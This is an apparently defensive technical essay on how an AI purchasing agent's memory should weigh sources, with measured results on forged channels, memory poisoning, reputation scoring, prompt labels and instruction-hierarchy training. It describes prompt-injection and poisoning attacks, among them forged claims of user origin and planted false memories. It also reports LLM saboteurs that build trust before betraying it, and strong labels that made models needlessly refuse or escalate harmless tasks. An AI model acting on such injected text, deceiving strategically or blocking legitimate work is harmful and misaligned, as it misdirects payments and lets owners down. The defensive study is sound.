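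In this formula, a source rated below 0.5 lowers the odds of whatever it claims. A web page rated 0.2 that names account B divides the odds of B by 4, so it counts as evidence for A. Fifty such pages multiply the odds of A by about 10³⁰. The zeros in Singh's last row are therefore partly due to the attacker's own messages, each of which strengthened the true belief.

By the same formula, a web page that names A counts against A. An attacker could therefore make the agent favour B by publishing the true value, A, on seven web pages, which would divide A's odds by 4⁷ = 16,384 and more than cancel the 6,561. Singh didn't test this attack, and it depends on there being only two values. The memory can prevent it by treating any rating below the neutral point, here 0.5, as exactly neutral, so that web pages leave the belief unchanged.

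These sums assume that ordinary code does the updating, but in many agents the language model reads the conflicting messages and decides. Kawada and Kellis measured how nine models combined their own answer to an arithmetic problem with a different answer supplied from outside. Bayes' rule gives the existing log odds a weight of 1 when new evidence arrives, but the models gave them between 0.20 and 0.65. If the same weights applied to the purchasing agent's odds of 6,561 to 1, and each forged message were still worth a factor of 9, one to three messages would be enough instead of five. These counts are speculative because the study tested arithmetic, not bank accounts, but they suggest that leaving the weighing to the model makes a forger's job easier.

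### Why a longer list of values helps the attacker

Singh's guarantee for ratings up to 0.5 also depends on there being two possible values. With n values, a message multiplies the odds of the value it names, against any one alternative, by

r(n − 1)/(1 − r).

This equals 1 when r = 1/n, so the neutral point is 0.5 for two values and 0.1 for ten. Kawada and Kellis give the same expression in logarithms for an ideal reasoner whose source spreads its errors evenly. The threshold also matches a definition from the philosophy of testimony. *Low prior probability and witness reliability* defines a minimally reliable witness as one whose testimony is more probable when it is true than when it is false. A source that is right 20% of the time meets that standard when there are ten equally likely answers, because guessing would be right only 10% of the time.

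Suppose the memory lists ten possible accounts. Each of four genuine messages rated 0.9 now multiplies the odds of A by 81, which brings them to about 43 million to 1. Each web page rated 0.2 multiplies the odds of B by 2.25, so 22 pages are enough to make B more likely than A. In Singh's test, 50 messages with the same 0.2 rating did not change the result.

An attacker can also lengthen the list, because Nous adds a value whenever a message names one it hasn't seen. Web pages that mention eight invented accounts would take the list from two values to ten and lower the neutral point from 0.5 to 0.1.

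The second step of the update is at fault because it spreads the probability of error evenly over the wrong values. That is reasonable for honest mistakes. Two clerks who mistype an account number will rarely produce the same wrong number, so a number that appears in two messages is probably right. But a forger names account B every time, so agreement between forged messages is not evidence that the account is correct.

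Kawada and Kellis's general formula handles this better because it has a separate term for the probability that a mistaken source names this value. For a source whose false messages always name B, that probability is 1. The factor of n − 1 then disappears, and the neutral point returns to 0.5 however long the list is. A designer who expects deliberate attacks should use this setting and still treat ratings below 0.5 as neutral.

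### The chance that the whole channel is forged

Even with the right neutral point, r accounts only for independent errors in individual messages. If errors are independent, five agreeing messages at r = 0.9 are almost certainly right, but someone who has taken over the registry controls all five. The calculation therefore also needs f, the probability that the whole channel is forged.

Assume that a forged channel always names B, and that an honest one names the right account with probability r each time, independently. With two possible accounts, k messages that all name B then multiply its odds by

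[(1 − f)r^k + f] / [(1 − f)(1 − r)^k + f].

The top of this fraction is never more than 1 and the bottom is never less than f, so the result can't exceed 1/f, however many messages there are. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.01, five messages multiply the odds by about 59. If f were 0, they would multiply the odds by 59,049.

| Agreeing messages at r = 0.9 | f = 0 | f = 0.001 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
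| 1 | 9 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 729 | 365 | 67 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 585 | 59 | 6.3 |
| 10 | about 3.5 billion | 349 | 36 | 4.1 |

If the agent starts from even odds and pays a $100,000 invoice to account B after five such messages, the expected loss is about $1,660. Without f, the calculated loss is below $2.

The figures also fall after a certain number of messages. With f at 0.01, three messages give a higher figure than five, and ten give about half the figure for three. An honest channel that is right 90% of the time should occasionally contradict itself, so a long unanimous run starts to suggest that something else is producing the messages.

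*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes this effect in police line-ups. In one example, a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and about 13% of the time if innocent. In a small share of line-ups, something draws attention to the suspect, and witnesses choose that person 90% of the time whether or not the suspect is guilty. If this happens in 1% of line-ups and the prior probability of guilt is 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if it happens in only one line-up in ten thousand, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues modelled procedural errors, but forgery is a worse case because a forger can deliberately make all the forged messages agree.

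The fall depends on honest messages varying independently, and they don't always. If the agent reads the same registry row five times, an honest registry will return the same account each time. The repeats then change nothing, and with f at 0.01 all five readings together are worth 8.3, the same as one. Kawada and Kellis write that an ideal reasoner discounts a perfectly correlated second message entirely. The purchasing agent's memory should therefore count a registry row once, however often the agent looks it up.

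Including f also changes the result when two channels disagree. Suppose four messages from one channel name A and five from another name B, all rated 0.9, and each channel has an independent 1% chance of being forged. The simple formula gives odds of 9 to 1 for B. With f included, the messages for A count for about 65 to 1 and those for B about 59 to 1, so the odds are nearly even, which is a good reason to ask the owner before paying anyone.

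### Language models count the copies

Some language models don't discount repetition in this way. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on false claims about invented people, so the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each claim appeared in one or more news reports from invented outlets. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted. For the last column, each model also read a note saying that all three reports were reprints of one wire story.

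| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| phi4 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies of a report as confirmation, and a note saying that the copies shared a source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash believed most of the claims after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note, and its belief in the claims did not rise by a statistically significant amount from one report to three. None of the four is among today's strongest models, so the figures may not apply to a current agent.

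Changing the outlets' names had a large effect. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%. An agent could therefore trust a forged registry row more if the same claim also appeared in an email and a stored note, each with a different tag, even though all three would be wrong for the same reason.

In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), telling models to consider the credibility of sources reduced the effect of repetition, but not enough to restore their original ranking of sources. Removing the repeats in code before they reach the model is safer.

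### An attacker chooses when to forge

Operators can't reliably estimate f from the logs, because attackers choose when to attack. If 300 registry updates have gone through without a forgery, a standard statistical rule puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, but that rule assumes that forgeries occur at random.

Attackers also choose what the forged message says. Suppose one registry update in 10,000 is forged, and one in 1,000 is a genuine change of bank account. An attacker who wants money will forge only changes of account, so about one such change in eleven is a forgery. For the purchasing agent's decision, f is therefore about 0.09 rather than 0.0001, and no number of agreeing messages can multiply the odds by more than 11. These frequencies are invented, but f will rise in the same way for any field that rarely changes for honest reasons and that attackers want to change.

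An attacker may even build a clean record as part of the attack. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) describes 188 games of The Resistance: Avalon in which language models with secret roles completed or sabotaged missions. In 75% of the games where the models had more room to reason, saboteurs let early missions succeed to build trust, then sabotaged later ones. They did this in 36% of the games where the models had little room to reason. Players with good reputations were also chosen for 46% more teams. The game rewards this patience, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real attackers wait.

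*Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT* (2025) simulated a similar attack on a network of devices that learned which members to trust. The hostile members behaved honestly for the first 25 of 100 rounds. During those rounds, nothing in their behaviour revealed them, and the system performed about as well as it did with no attack. When they began attacking, detection almost completely failed, and the system had not recovered by the end of the run.

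The Drift attackers may also have waited, since they had probably been inside Salesloft's development platform for months before they used the tokens in August. A log from July would have shown only normal traffic from a trusted partner, so a clean log is weak evidence for lowering an estimate of f. The estimate should start from the inventory, by counting the people and programs that can write to the channel and working out what an attacker would need to act as one of them.

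## Set the trust ratings and count the cost of caution

A clean log is weak evidence that a channel is safe, so an operator may decide to rate every channel lower. This does little against an attacker who has taken over the registry, because forged and genuine rows lose the same weight. It does make the agent less sure when nobody is attacking. If the agent starts from even odds, four registry messages naming account A make it 6,561 times as likely as account B to be the right one at a rating of 0.9, but only about five times as likely at 0.6. To be 99% sure before it pays, the agent needs three independent confirmations at the higher rating and twelve at the lower one.

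### True corrections get lost as well

Lowering one channel's rating relative to the others weakens both forged and honest messages on that channel. A supplier that really has moved to account B would need 22 emails to overturn four registry messages, just as an attacker with access to its mailbox would.

To measure how much this caution reduces accuracy, Singh sent true corrections to the Nous memory through a channel rated 0.3. Accuracy averaged 54% with the source ceiling, down from 100% without it. It was 88% in scenarios where conflicting statements were sparse and 21% in the noisiest ones. These tests were synthetic too, so the percentages would differ in a real deployment, but accuracy would still fall because the ceiling blocks true corrections along with false ones.

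Part of the loss probably occurs because Nous counts a message rated below its neutral point as evidence against whatever the message names. Treating such ratings as neutral would remove that effect, but the agent would then ignore the correction, which still wouldn't help the supplier.

An operator can also tell the model in words not to rely on a source. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested five language models on access requests, which they could grant, deny or escalate to someone else based on a stored note about the user's clearance. When the note was correct and stated plainly, all five decided every case correctly. When the prompt added that the note was unreliable and that the model should escalate any decision that depended on it, all five escalated every case. Every decision depended on the note, so the models were following the instruction. A milder label, which said that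 nobody had verified the note, led to needless escalation in 0% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

### The Aegis experiments

*Utility Under Attack* contains the most detailed measurements of this trade-off. Its author, Arulnidhi Karunanidhi of Quantify Labs, tested Aegis, the company's own open-source agent memory. Most of the results are unflattering to Aegis, which makes bias in its favor less of a concern.

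The experiments used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions whose answers are buried in long chat histories. For 120 of the questions, a language model invented a false answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it as fact. In one example, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, but the planted exchange gives the number as 15. The 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the corpus. They reused key words from the questions but contained no instructions, and Karunanidhi did not try to tune them against the search system.

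Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A false memory ranked first in the search results for every question, and false memories filled three of the fifteen places (20%) in the retrieved text.

Aegis screens every text before storing it, and the screening refused none of the 360. The same pipeline caught 83.2% of hidden instructions in a standard test, so it is not a weak detector. Its false-alarm rate on harmless text containing suspicious words was 3.5%. (The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but that rate belongs to a version that lacks the language-model stage and caught 62%.) But to reject the sentence about 15 playlists, a screen would need the information that the user has 20.

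That leaves the search ranking. Aegis gives each memory a score, which is a weighted sum of several terms:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + smaller terms.

Similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question in meaning. Trust depends only on the source tag and is 0 for untrusted content, 0.7 for internal content and 1 for the system's own. Suppose a false memory is untrusted, the true one is internal, and the smaller terms are equal. The false memory then ranks higher if

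w_s × (similarity of false − similarity of true) > 0.7 × w_t,

which means that its advantage in similarity must exceed 0.7 × w_t / w_s. Aegis shipped with w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15, so the margin was 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories had gained 0.32 in similarity through being phrased like the questions, which was easily enough. With this setting, accuracy was 0.317, against 0.300 with the trust term switched off, a difference well within chance (p = 0.80).

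Karunanidhi then changed the weights to w_s = 0.45 and w_t = 0.35, which widened the margin to 0.544, and built two more corpora. The first contained the same poison, along with harmless content tagged untrusted, which made up about 19% of the corpus. The second had no poison, but the memories containing the true answers were tagged untrusted.

| Corpus | Accuracy without the trust term | Shipped weights | Higher trust weight |
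|---|---|---|---|
| Poison only | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.475 |
| Poison and harmless untrusted content | 0.3167 | not tested | 0.7000 |
| No poison, true evidence untrusted | 0.8583 | not tested | 0.0417 |

In the first row's corpus, only poison had the untrusted tag, so the tag alone identified it. In the second row's corpus, about 94% of untrusted content was harmless, and the higher weight still helped. Karunanidhi warns that 0.7000 is a best case, because none of that harmless content was needed to answer a question and removing it also removed distractions.

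In the third corpus, no memory containing a true answer reached the fifteen places for any of the 120 questions. Karunanidhi calls the higher weight "a hard exclusion filter wearing the costume of a soft one." It lowers the score of every untrusted memory by 0.245 relative to an internal one, while even a perfect match in meaning adds only 0.45.

The exclusion seems to remove a larger share of honest content than of the attacker's. In the second corpus, the higher weight cut the share of harmless untrusted memories in the retrieved text from 6.56% to zero. In the first, it cut the share of poison only from 20% to 8.8%. These figures come from different corpora, but a plausible reason for the gap is that an attacker words a false memory to match the expected question, while someone writing an ordinary web page does not. The false memory can therefore rank below the true one and still make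 the top fifteen.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works, because any weight that keeps out a determined attacker also keeps out honest untrusted content. The arithmetic supports this for similar systems, but the study measured only two settings, with one search model and one system. The attacker was also not very determined, and a more capable one would probably gain more than 0.32 in similarity.

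Karunanidhi argues that a real deployment's loss is proportional to the share of its evidence that arrives untrusted, so if a tenth is untrusted, the agent loses about a tenth of the questions it could have answered. By a rough calculation from the table, the higher weight would then improve overall accuracy only if attackers targeted about two questions in five. But accuracy counts "I don't know" as no better than a false answer, and 96.2% of the agent's answers in the third corpus were "I don't know". The purchasing agent does less harm by refusing, which delays a payment, than by giving a false answer, which sends the payment to a thief.

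A test can easily miss how much a defence impairs ordinary use. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four memory defences on ordinary conversations with no attack and found no detectable loss of accuracy from any of them. One was a provenance check that blocked anything that did not come from the user. The conversations had no origin field, so the software treated every turn as the user's and the check never fired. The result therefore doesn't show how the check would affect an agent that gets much of its information from email.

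### The same bonus when the forger has it

All the Aegis experiments assume that attackers can't raise their own trust level. The software enforces part of this by preventing a program that writes to the memory from claiming a higher level than its own. But someone who steals that program's token gets its level. Karunanidhi says the study assumes rather than shows that the labels are correct.

The study did not test a false memory with a trusted tag, so the numbers in the table below are inferences from its ranking formula, with the smaller terms held equal. A positive number is the similarity advantage a false memory needs to outrank the true one. A negative number is how much less similar it can be and still rank higher.

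| Tag on the false memory | Tag on the true memory | Shipped weights | Higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrusted | internal | 0.175 | 0.544 |
| internal | internal | 0 | 0 |
| system | internal | −0.075 | −0.233 |
| internal | untrusted | −0.175 | −0.544 |

If both memories are internal, the trust term cancels out, and the 0.32 gained through phrasing decides the ranking at either setting. Accuracy against poison, which the higher weight had raised to 0.475, would therefore probably drop back to about 0.300.

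In the last two rows, the bonus helps the forger, and a higher weight increases it. The last row shows the purchasing agent's situation when a supplier has really changed banks. The supplier's email with the new account is untrusted, while the attacker's forged entry in the registry is internal. At the higher weight, the forged entry ranks first even if it matches the question much less closely, so the attacker doesn't have to word it carefully. An operator who raises the trust weight after an attack from the web makes any later forgery of a trusted channel more effective.

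### Ratings learned from past behaviour

So far the operator has chosen the ratings by hand. Shi and colleagues argue that this can't keep up with the number of sources. They cite a count of more than 34,000 third-party tool endpoints in one store for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. At that scale, they argue, fixed lists of approved sources are not enough, and systems need to weight sources by reputation. This is a good argument for an agent that picks tools from an open catalogue, but it matters less for the purchasing agent, whose operator has four channels to rate.

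*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a shared memory that learns a trust score for every agent that writes to it. Consistent writes raise the score slightly, while contradictory or suspicious ones lower it by more. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete. Bhardwaj tested this against a sleeper, an agent that behaved normally for 100 operations and then began to insert contradictory content. The sleeper's score fell 72%, from 0.902 to 0.249, which was low enough to block it.

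The block comes late, however. Bhardwaj doesn't report how many hostile writes got through first, but the number can be estimated in two ways from the published figures. The paper's update formula starts every agent at 1.0 and subtracts at most 0.02 for each contradictory write, and the penalty shrinks as the agent's history grows. After 100 good operations, it would take about 84 contradictory writes to push the score below 0.3. The test used a different rule that started at 0.667. If every hostile write in the test carried the same penalty, the reported scores imply a block after about 77 hostile writes. An attacker who wants a single payment to go to account B needs only one hostile write. Until the block, the score gives no protection, because SuperLocalMemory does not yet use it to rank search results.

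Honest sources are also penalized for contradicting stored records. A clerk who enters a supplier's new account contradicts the stored one, just as a forger would. A false account for a new supplier contradicts nothing, so the forger loses no trust.

Any learned score depends on someone noticing the lies. *Dynamic Persuasion*, a 2026 economic model of a seller with a reputation to protect, gives a formula for this. If the seller passes off a share u of its bad goods as good, and buyers detect a share γ of those lies, then *Dynamic Persuasion* shows that the score settles at

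(1 − u) / (1 − u + γu).

A seller who lies about half of its bad goods and gets caught one time in ten ends up with a score of about 0.91, because undetected lies don't lower the score.

Attackers can also distort scores that rely on other people's feedback by supplying fake feedback. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a public system for rating AI agents. Among agents with both genuine and suspected fake feedback, removing the suspected fakes lowered the median score by 15.9 points. Popularity is also a poor measure of trustworthiness. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) compared the karma of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with a language model's trustworthiness scores for their comments, and found almost no correlation (0.02).

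Checking each message as well as the source's history can help. In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents debate the same problem, then combined their answers using both each agent's record and the quality of its current answer. When an attacker controlled some of the agents, this method got 61.95% of mathematics problems right, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative. It works partly because every agent answers the same question, so the system can compare their answers. The purchasing agent often can't make that comparison because it has only one source for a supplier's new account number.

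Even a perfectly learned score would not protect against a forged channel. The score belongs to the tag, so whoever obtains the tag gets the score. ENISA, the European Union's network security agency, calls this attack reputation theft in *Reputation-based Systems* (2007). It warns that highly rated participants are more likely to be victims, and it assigns the remedy to the system that checks identities. A long record of accurate rows therefore makes the registry a more attractive target, and it gives a forger's first row the same high rating as a clerk's.

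ENISA points out that the theft can also damage the victim. In a memory like SuperLocalMemory, an attacker with the registry's token could write obvious contradictions until the registry's trust score fell below 0.3. The real clerks could then not record anything.

### Choosing the ratings

No single number can account for honest mistakes, forgery and the size of the payment all at once. The following procedure keeps them apart.

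1. Rate each channel separately for each kind of fact. The registry may deserve a high rating for a supplier's postal address and still need extra care over a new bank account. ENISA mentions separate scores for different types of transaction, because some cheats build a reputation on small sales and then use it for one large fraud.
2. Base the rating on honest errors. Compare a sample of past messages with records that someone has checked. If 196 out of 200 were right, start at 0.98.
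3. Keep the chance that the whole channel is forged as a separate number, and don't lower the rating to allow for it.
4. Let a low-rated message raise a question even if it can't change a belief. A true change of account that arrives by email then at least reaches the owner.
5. Decide from the money at stake when the agent must ask. If asking costs c and a wrong payment costs L, ask whenever the chance of error is above c/L.
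6. Use learned scores only to lower trust below the operator's rating, never to raise it. When a score drops, have someone investigate before cutting off the source.
7. Test with true corrections as well as attacks. Send some through every channel and count how many the agent accepts, asks about or ignores.

Step 5 shows that caution can cost little if the agent asks only about changed accounts. Suppose confirming an account with the supplier takes $20 of the owner's time. Registry messages can multiply the odds that an account has changed by at most 11, the limit given earlier. If the odds start even, the chance of error therefore stays above 8%, however many rows agree, and the agent should ask about any changed account when the invoice is for more than about $240. If 10,000 registry updates include ten genuine account changes and one forged one, the owner answers at most eleven questions,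 at a cost of up to $220. Asking about all 10,000 updates would cost $200,000, and the owner would probably stop reading the questions long before the forged one arrived.

Memory search needs a different kind of limit, because a penalty on the score can shut out a source completely. Karunanidhi proposes a cap on how many of the retrieved places untrusted content may fill. A false memory could not get past the cap by matching the question more closely, and true evidence from untrusted sources could still get in. Nobody has tested this on Aegis, and the size of the cap would matter. In the first experiment, false memories filled three of the fifteen places when there was no defence, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. A cap of one would have kept out two of them, but the third would probably have taken the only place open to true evidence from untrusted sources.

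The proposal limits only untrusted content, so it would not restrict a forged registry row. An operator could extend it by capping every source's share, including those of trusted sources. An attacker who controlled the registry could then fill perhaps five of the fifteen places, however many rows they added. This would help if other sources supplied the correct account for the remaining places, but if only the registry lists bank accounts, the attack would still need just one forged row.

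## Check whether the model follows the tag or the wording

The purchasing agent's action gate is ordinary code, so the text of an email can't stop it from looking up where an account number came from. Many agents only write the source tag into the prompt and rely on the language model to follow it. If the model follows the wording of the message instead, even an accurate tag gives no protection. The attacker no longer needs the registry's token or the owner's session, because the model may give the owner's authority to an email that merely says it comes from the owner.

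Agents with a gate still face part of this problem, because the gate checks only actions that someone wrote a rule for. The model decides what to tell the owner, what to save in its notes and which messages to ignore.

### Labels in the prompt

In *The Envelope Layer*, published in October 2026, Yuelin Han measured how well models respect such labels. In the experiment, one agent asks another to install a tool that would let the attacker steal a decoy file. Han ran each of three agent programs (Claude Code, HERMES and OpenClaw) with five Chinese models, so the Claude Code results do not come from Anthropic's Claude models.

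The request arrived with either a weak label, which identified it only as a message from another agent, or a strong label, which marked it as untrusted, with a warning not to follow any instructions in it. The system prompt repeated the strong label's warning. In half the trials, the attacker also added one line claiming that the message came directly from the user. Each of the 15 pairings of program and model went through all four conditions 20 times, for a total of 1,200 trials. Han counted a breach whenever the model failed to refuse outright, even if a later safeguard stopped the theft.

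| Program | No label | Weak label | Weak label, forged claim | Strong label | Strong label, forged claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 49% | 13% | 52% |
| HERMES | not measured | 72% | 71% | 34% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 86% | 28% | 23% |

The strong label worked well against the plain attack. The forged claim removed much of that protection on Claude Code and HERMES but made no significant difference on OpenClaw (p = 0.52). Over all 1,200 trials, the forged claim multiplied the odds of a breach by about twice as much under the strong label as under the weak one (interaction odds ratio 2.10, p = 0.022). Labels still help, but less so under forgery. On Claude Code, the strong label protected no better than the weak one once the attacker forged the source.

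The comparison with unlabelled messages is less exact than it looks in the table. Han never tested a forged claim without any label, so the 52% and 74% for Claude Code come from different attacks. The unlabelled trials also ran on different days, and an earlier run of the same test on OpenClaw had given 61% instead of 84%. When Han compared no label with the weak label on the same day, the weak label lowered the breach rate by 10 points on OpenClaw and 17 on Claude Code, neither a statistically significant drop. Drift as large as that between the two OpenClaw runs might explain the weak label's advantage, but it is too small to explain the strong label's advantage of 56 to 61 points.

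The forged claim's effect also varied widely among the five models, which the averages don't show. Under the strong label, it raised the breach rate from 0% to 10% for glm-5.3 and qwen3.8-max, and from 62% to 95% for kimi-k2.7-code. The effect varied even more between pairings of model and program. For deepseek-v4-pro, the forged claim raised the breach rate by 75 percentage points on Claude Code and lowered it by 5 on OpenClaw, though each figure rests on groups of only 20 trials. The programs differ in their prompts, their built-in safeguards and where they put the label, so Han can't say which difference is responsible. Developers should test the exact combination they plan to use.

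The agent's stored notes outweighed the label. In a second experiment with deepseek-v4-pro, the breach rate was 40% without any notes. It rose to 81% when the memory held a note that a similar task had succeeded, and fell to 6% when the note recorded a failure. On Claude Code, with the strong label and no forged claim, adding only the note about success raised the breach rate from 10% to 80%. The notes themselves were unlabeled. An operator who carefully labels incoming messages but forgets the notes, as in the first draft of the purchasing agent's inventory, may gain little protection.

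Strong labels can also block legitimate work. Han had other agents send harmless requests, and OpenClaw completed all 240 of its tasks with or without the label. On Claude Code, one of the tasks was to register a simple calculator tool. The strong label cut glm-5.3's completion rate from 100% to 0% and deepseek-v4-pro's from 95% to 15%, while MiniMax-M3's stayed at 100%.

### How a model represents the source of a text

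A chat model receives one long stream of text. Markers called role tags divide it into system instructions, user messages, the model's own reasoning, its replies and tool output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how models interpret these tags internally. They used a role probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state at each token and estimates which role the model has assigned to it.

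They built the probes as follows:

1. They collected passages of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with conversations.
2. They wrapped each passage in each of the five role tags, so that every role had exactly the same words.
3. They trained the probe to work out from the model's internal state which tag was around the passage.

Because the words never differed, the probe could learn only how a tag changes the model's internal state. In real conversations, messages tagged as the user's also sound like a user wrote them, so a probe trained on those could have learned the wording instead.

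Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening. It gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, and 83% with all the tags removed. When they put the whole conversation under the user tag, the probe still gave those passages an 85% probability of being reasoning, and only a 2% probability of being user text. So the probe was responding to style, even though it had learned only about tags. The model probably has one internal signal for both "tagged as reasoning" and "written like reasoning", with style affecting it more strongly.

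The result held for user messages in four open models. The researchers retagged the user messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. The probes still gave the text a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's, and never more than a 20% probability of being a tool's. The purchasing agent is in the same situation when it reads a correctly tagged email that sounds like its owner.

To test whether this affects attacks, the researchers planted the same hostile instruction in web pages, varied the text around it and had an agent summarise the pages. Over 1,000 trials, the attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group where the probe rated the instruction least like user text to 70% in the group where the rating was highest. Variants that falsely claimed the instruction came from the user made up 24% of the total, but all of the 5% that the probe rated most like user text.

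This is a correlation, so something else about the wording could affect both the probe and the agent. But the relationship also held among the variants that claimed user origin. Another type of attack provides more direct evidence. Rewording its hostile text to keep the argument but remove the resemblance to a trusted role cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%. Style can't be the whole explanation, though, because Han's forged claim had no clear effect on OpenClaw under the strong label.

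Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks rather than by tracking who is speaking. If so, a model's good score on published attacks is weak evidence of how it will handle a new one. They probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the conclusion may not hold for the largest current models.

They also found that the further into the prompt a token appeared, the less the model represented it as a system instruction. Adding system tags around the token made no difference. The model may therefore give less weight to a warning about untrusted email if it comes late in a long system prompt.

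### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can train a model to put some sources above others, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's version, in which system instructions come first, followed by those of the application's developer, the user and finally tools. Their definition starts from the set of all possible responses and goes down the ranking. If B is the set of responses still allowed and C is the set that satisfies the next role's instructions, then

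new B = B ∩ C if any response is in both, and otherwise B stays as it was.

A lower-ranked instruction therefore counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher one.

Read literally, this rule leaves a gap for the purchasing agent. Suppose the owner writes "pay this invoice" and an email says to use account B. The owner didn't name an account, so paying B satisfies both instructions, and the email determines where the money goes. To create a conflict that the rule can resolve, the system prompt has to state that account numbers may come only from the registry. The ranking also can't settle which tool has the correct facts. It ranks instructions from four kinds of speaker, and it puts the registry, the email and the web in the same bottom role because all three reach the model through tools.

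Guo and colleagues wrote simple training tasks, each with a high-priority instruction that a short program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote conflicting low-priority messages, tried them on the model being trained, and revised them until they worked or it ran out of attempts. The model being trained earned a reward for following the high-priority instruction. Some tasks only looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as a failure, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything.

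The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, and its average score across 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks to the model, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attack in eight still succeeded. The model also improved on a test that used fake system messages, a kind of forged claim the researchers had left out of training. This is some evidence that it learned more than a list of known attacks, but it doesn't show whether training changed how the model represents its sources internally. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to check this.

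The training reduced ability only slightly. Scores on difficult science and mathematics questions barely changed, but the share of ordinary chat answers that beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

The gains depended on which levels conflicted. The score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 for conflicts between user and developer instructions, but stayed at 0.86 for conflicts between system and developer instructions. A single average can hide poor performance on one pair of levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five levels and tests every pair separately. With k levels there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so five levels give ten. The purchasing agent also has ten pairs if the operator counts its stored notes along with its four channels.

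### Building the source into the model

Training leaves the model to work out what a tag means. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang and colleagues change the model itself, so that the four origin labels they attach to tokens affect its calculations directly. Their main change is to attention, the step in which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the one it is processing. A standard model scores each pair of tokens by content alone. The new version adds a term that depends only on where the two tokens came from:

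score = content score + b(origin of current token, origin of earlier token).

When the current token belongs to the user or the assistant and the earlier one is outside content, b starts as a large negative number; for all other pairs, it starts at zero. The model exponentiates the scores to get weights, so a b of −10, for example, would divide the outside token's weight by about 22,000 relative to the others. Hardly any of the outside text reaches the answer, however persuasive it is.

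The table shows attack success rates for LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The model in the middle row had the same training against attacks but not the design changes. The last column covers two attacks that the researchers optimised with full access to the model.

| Version | Test set similar to the training data | Three unfamiliar test sets | Optimised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.5% | 17% to 24% | 48% to 51% |
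| Training only | 0.8% | 0.3% to 8.6% | 3% to 20% |
| Origin built in | 0.7% | 0% to 0.03% | under 2% |

Training alone did about as well on familiar attacks, so the new design's advantage is on unfamiliar ones. Almost all of that advantage comes from the attention term. When the researchers set b to zero in the finished model but left the origin labels in its input, attacks on the unfamiliar test sets succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, more often than with no defence. This fits the finding that models don't reliably act on a tag just because it is in their input. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because this model was trained with the outside text almost hidden from it and never had to learn to resist that text.

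As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the design suppresses everything with the outside label, facts as well as instructions, which seriously limits its practical use. If the purchasing agent's email had that label, the agent could hardly read it, let alone tell the owner that the supplier claims to have changed banks. The general test of usefulness doesn't measure this limitation, because it used open-ended instructions rather than tasks that depend on outside documents. On that test, judges preferred the modified LLaMA's answers to the original's 49% of the time, close to an even split.

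The labels in the experiment were also unusually precise. In the training data and the similar test set, the injected instruction had the outside label while the document around it had a trusted one. A mail connector can't separate the two without knowing which sentence is the attack. It can only label the whole email, so the operator must choose between an agent that can't read its mail and one that is open to whatever the mail contains. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing sources into more levels and suppressing some only moderately, which would make the choice less stark but bring back some of the risk.

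### Results for current models

AI companies publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of the company's automated injections through outside content, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI trains the model against an automated attacker, much as Guo and colleagues did.

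Such figures count single attempts, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would give an attacker about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also published results from Gray Swan, an outside testing company, on 1,810 selected attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but 8.5% would still be a high failure rate for an agent that pays invoices unsupervised.

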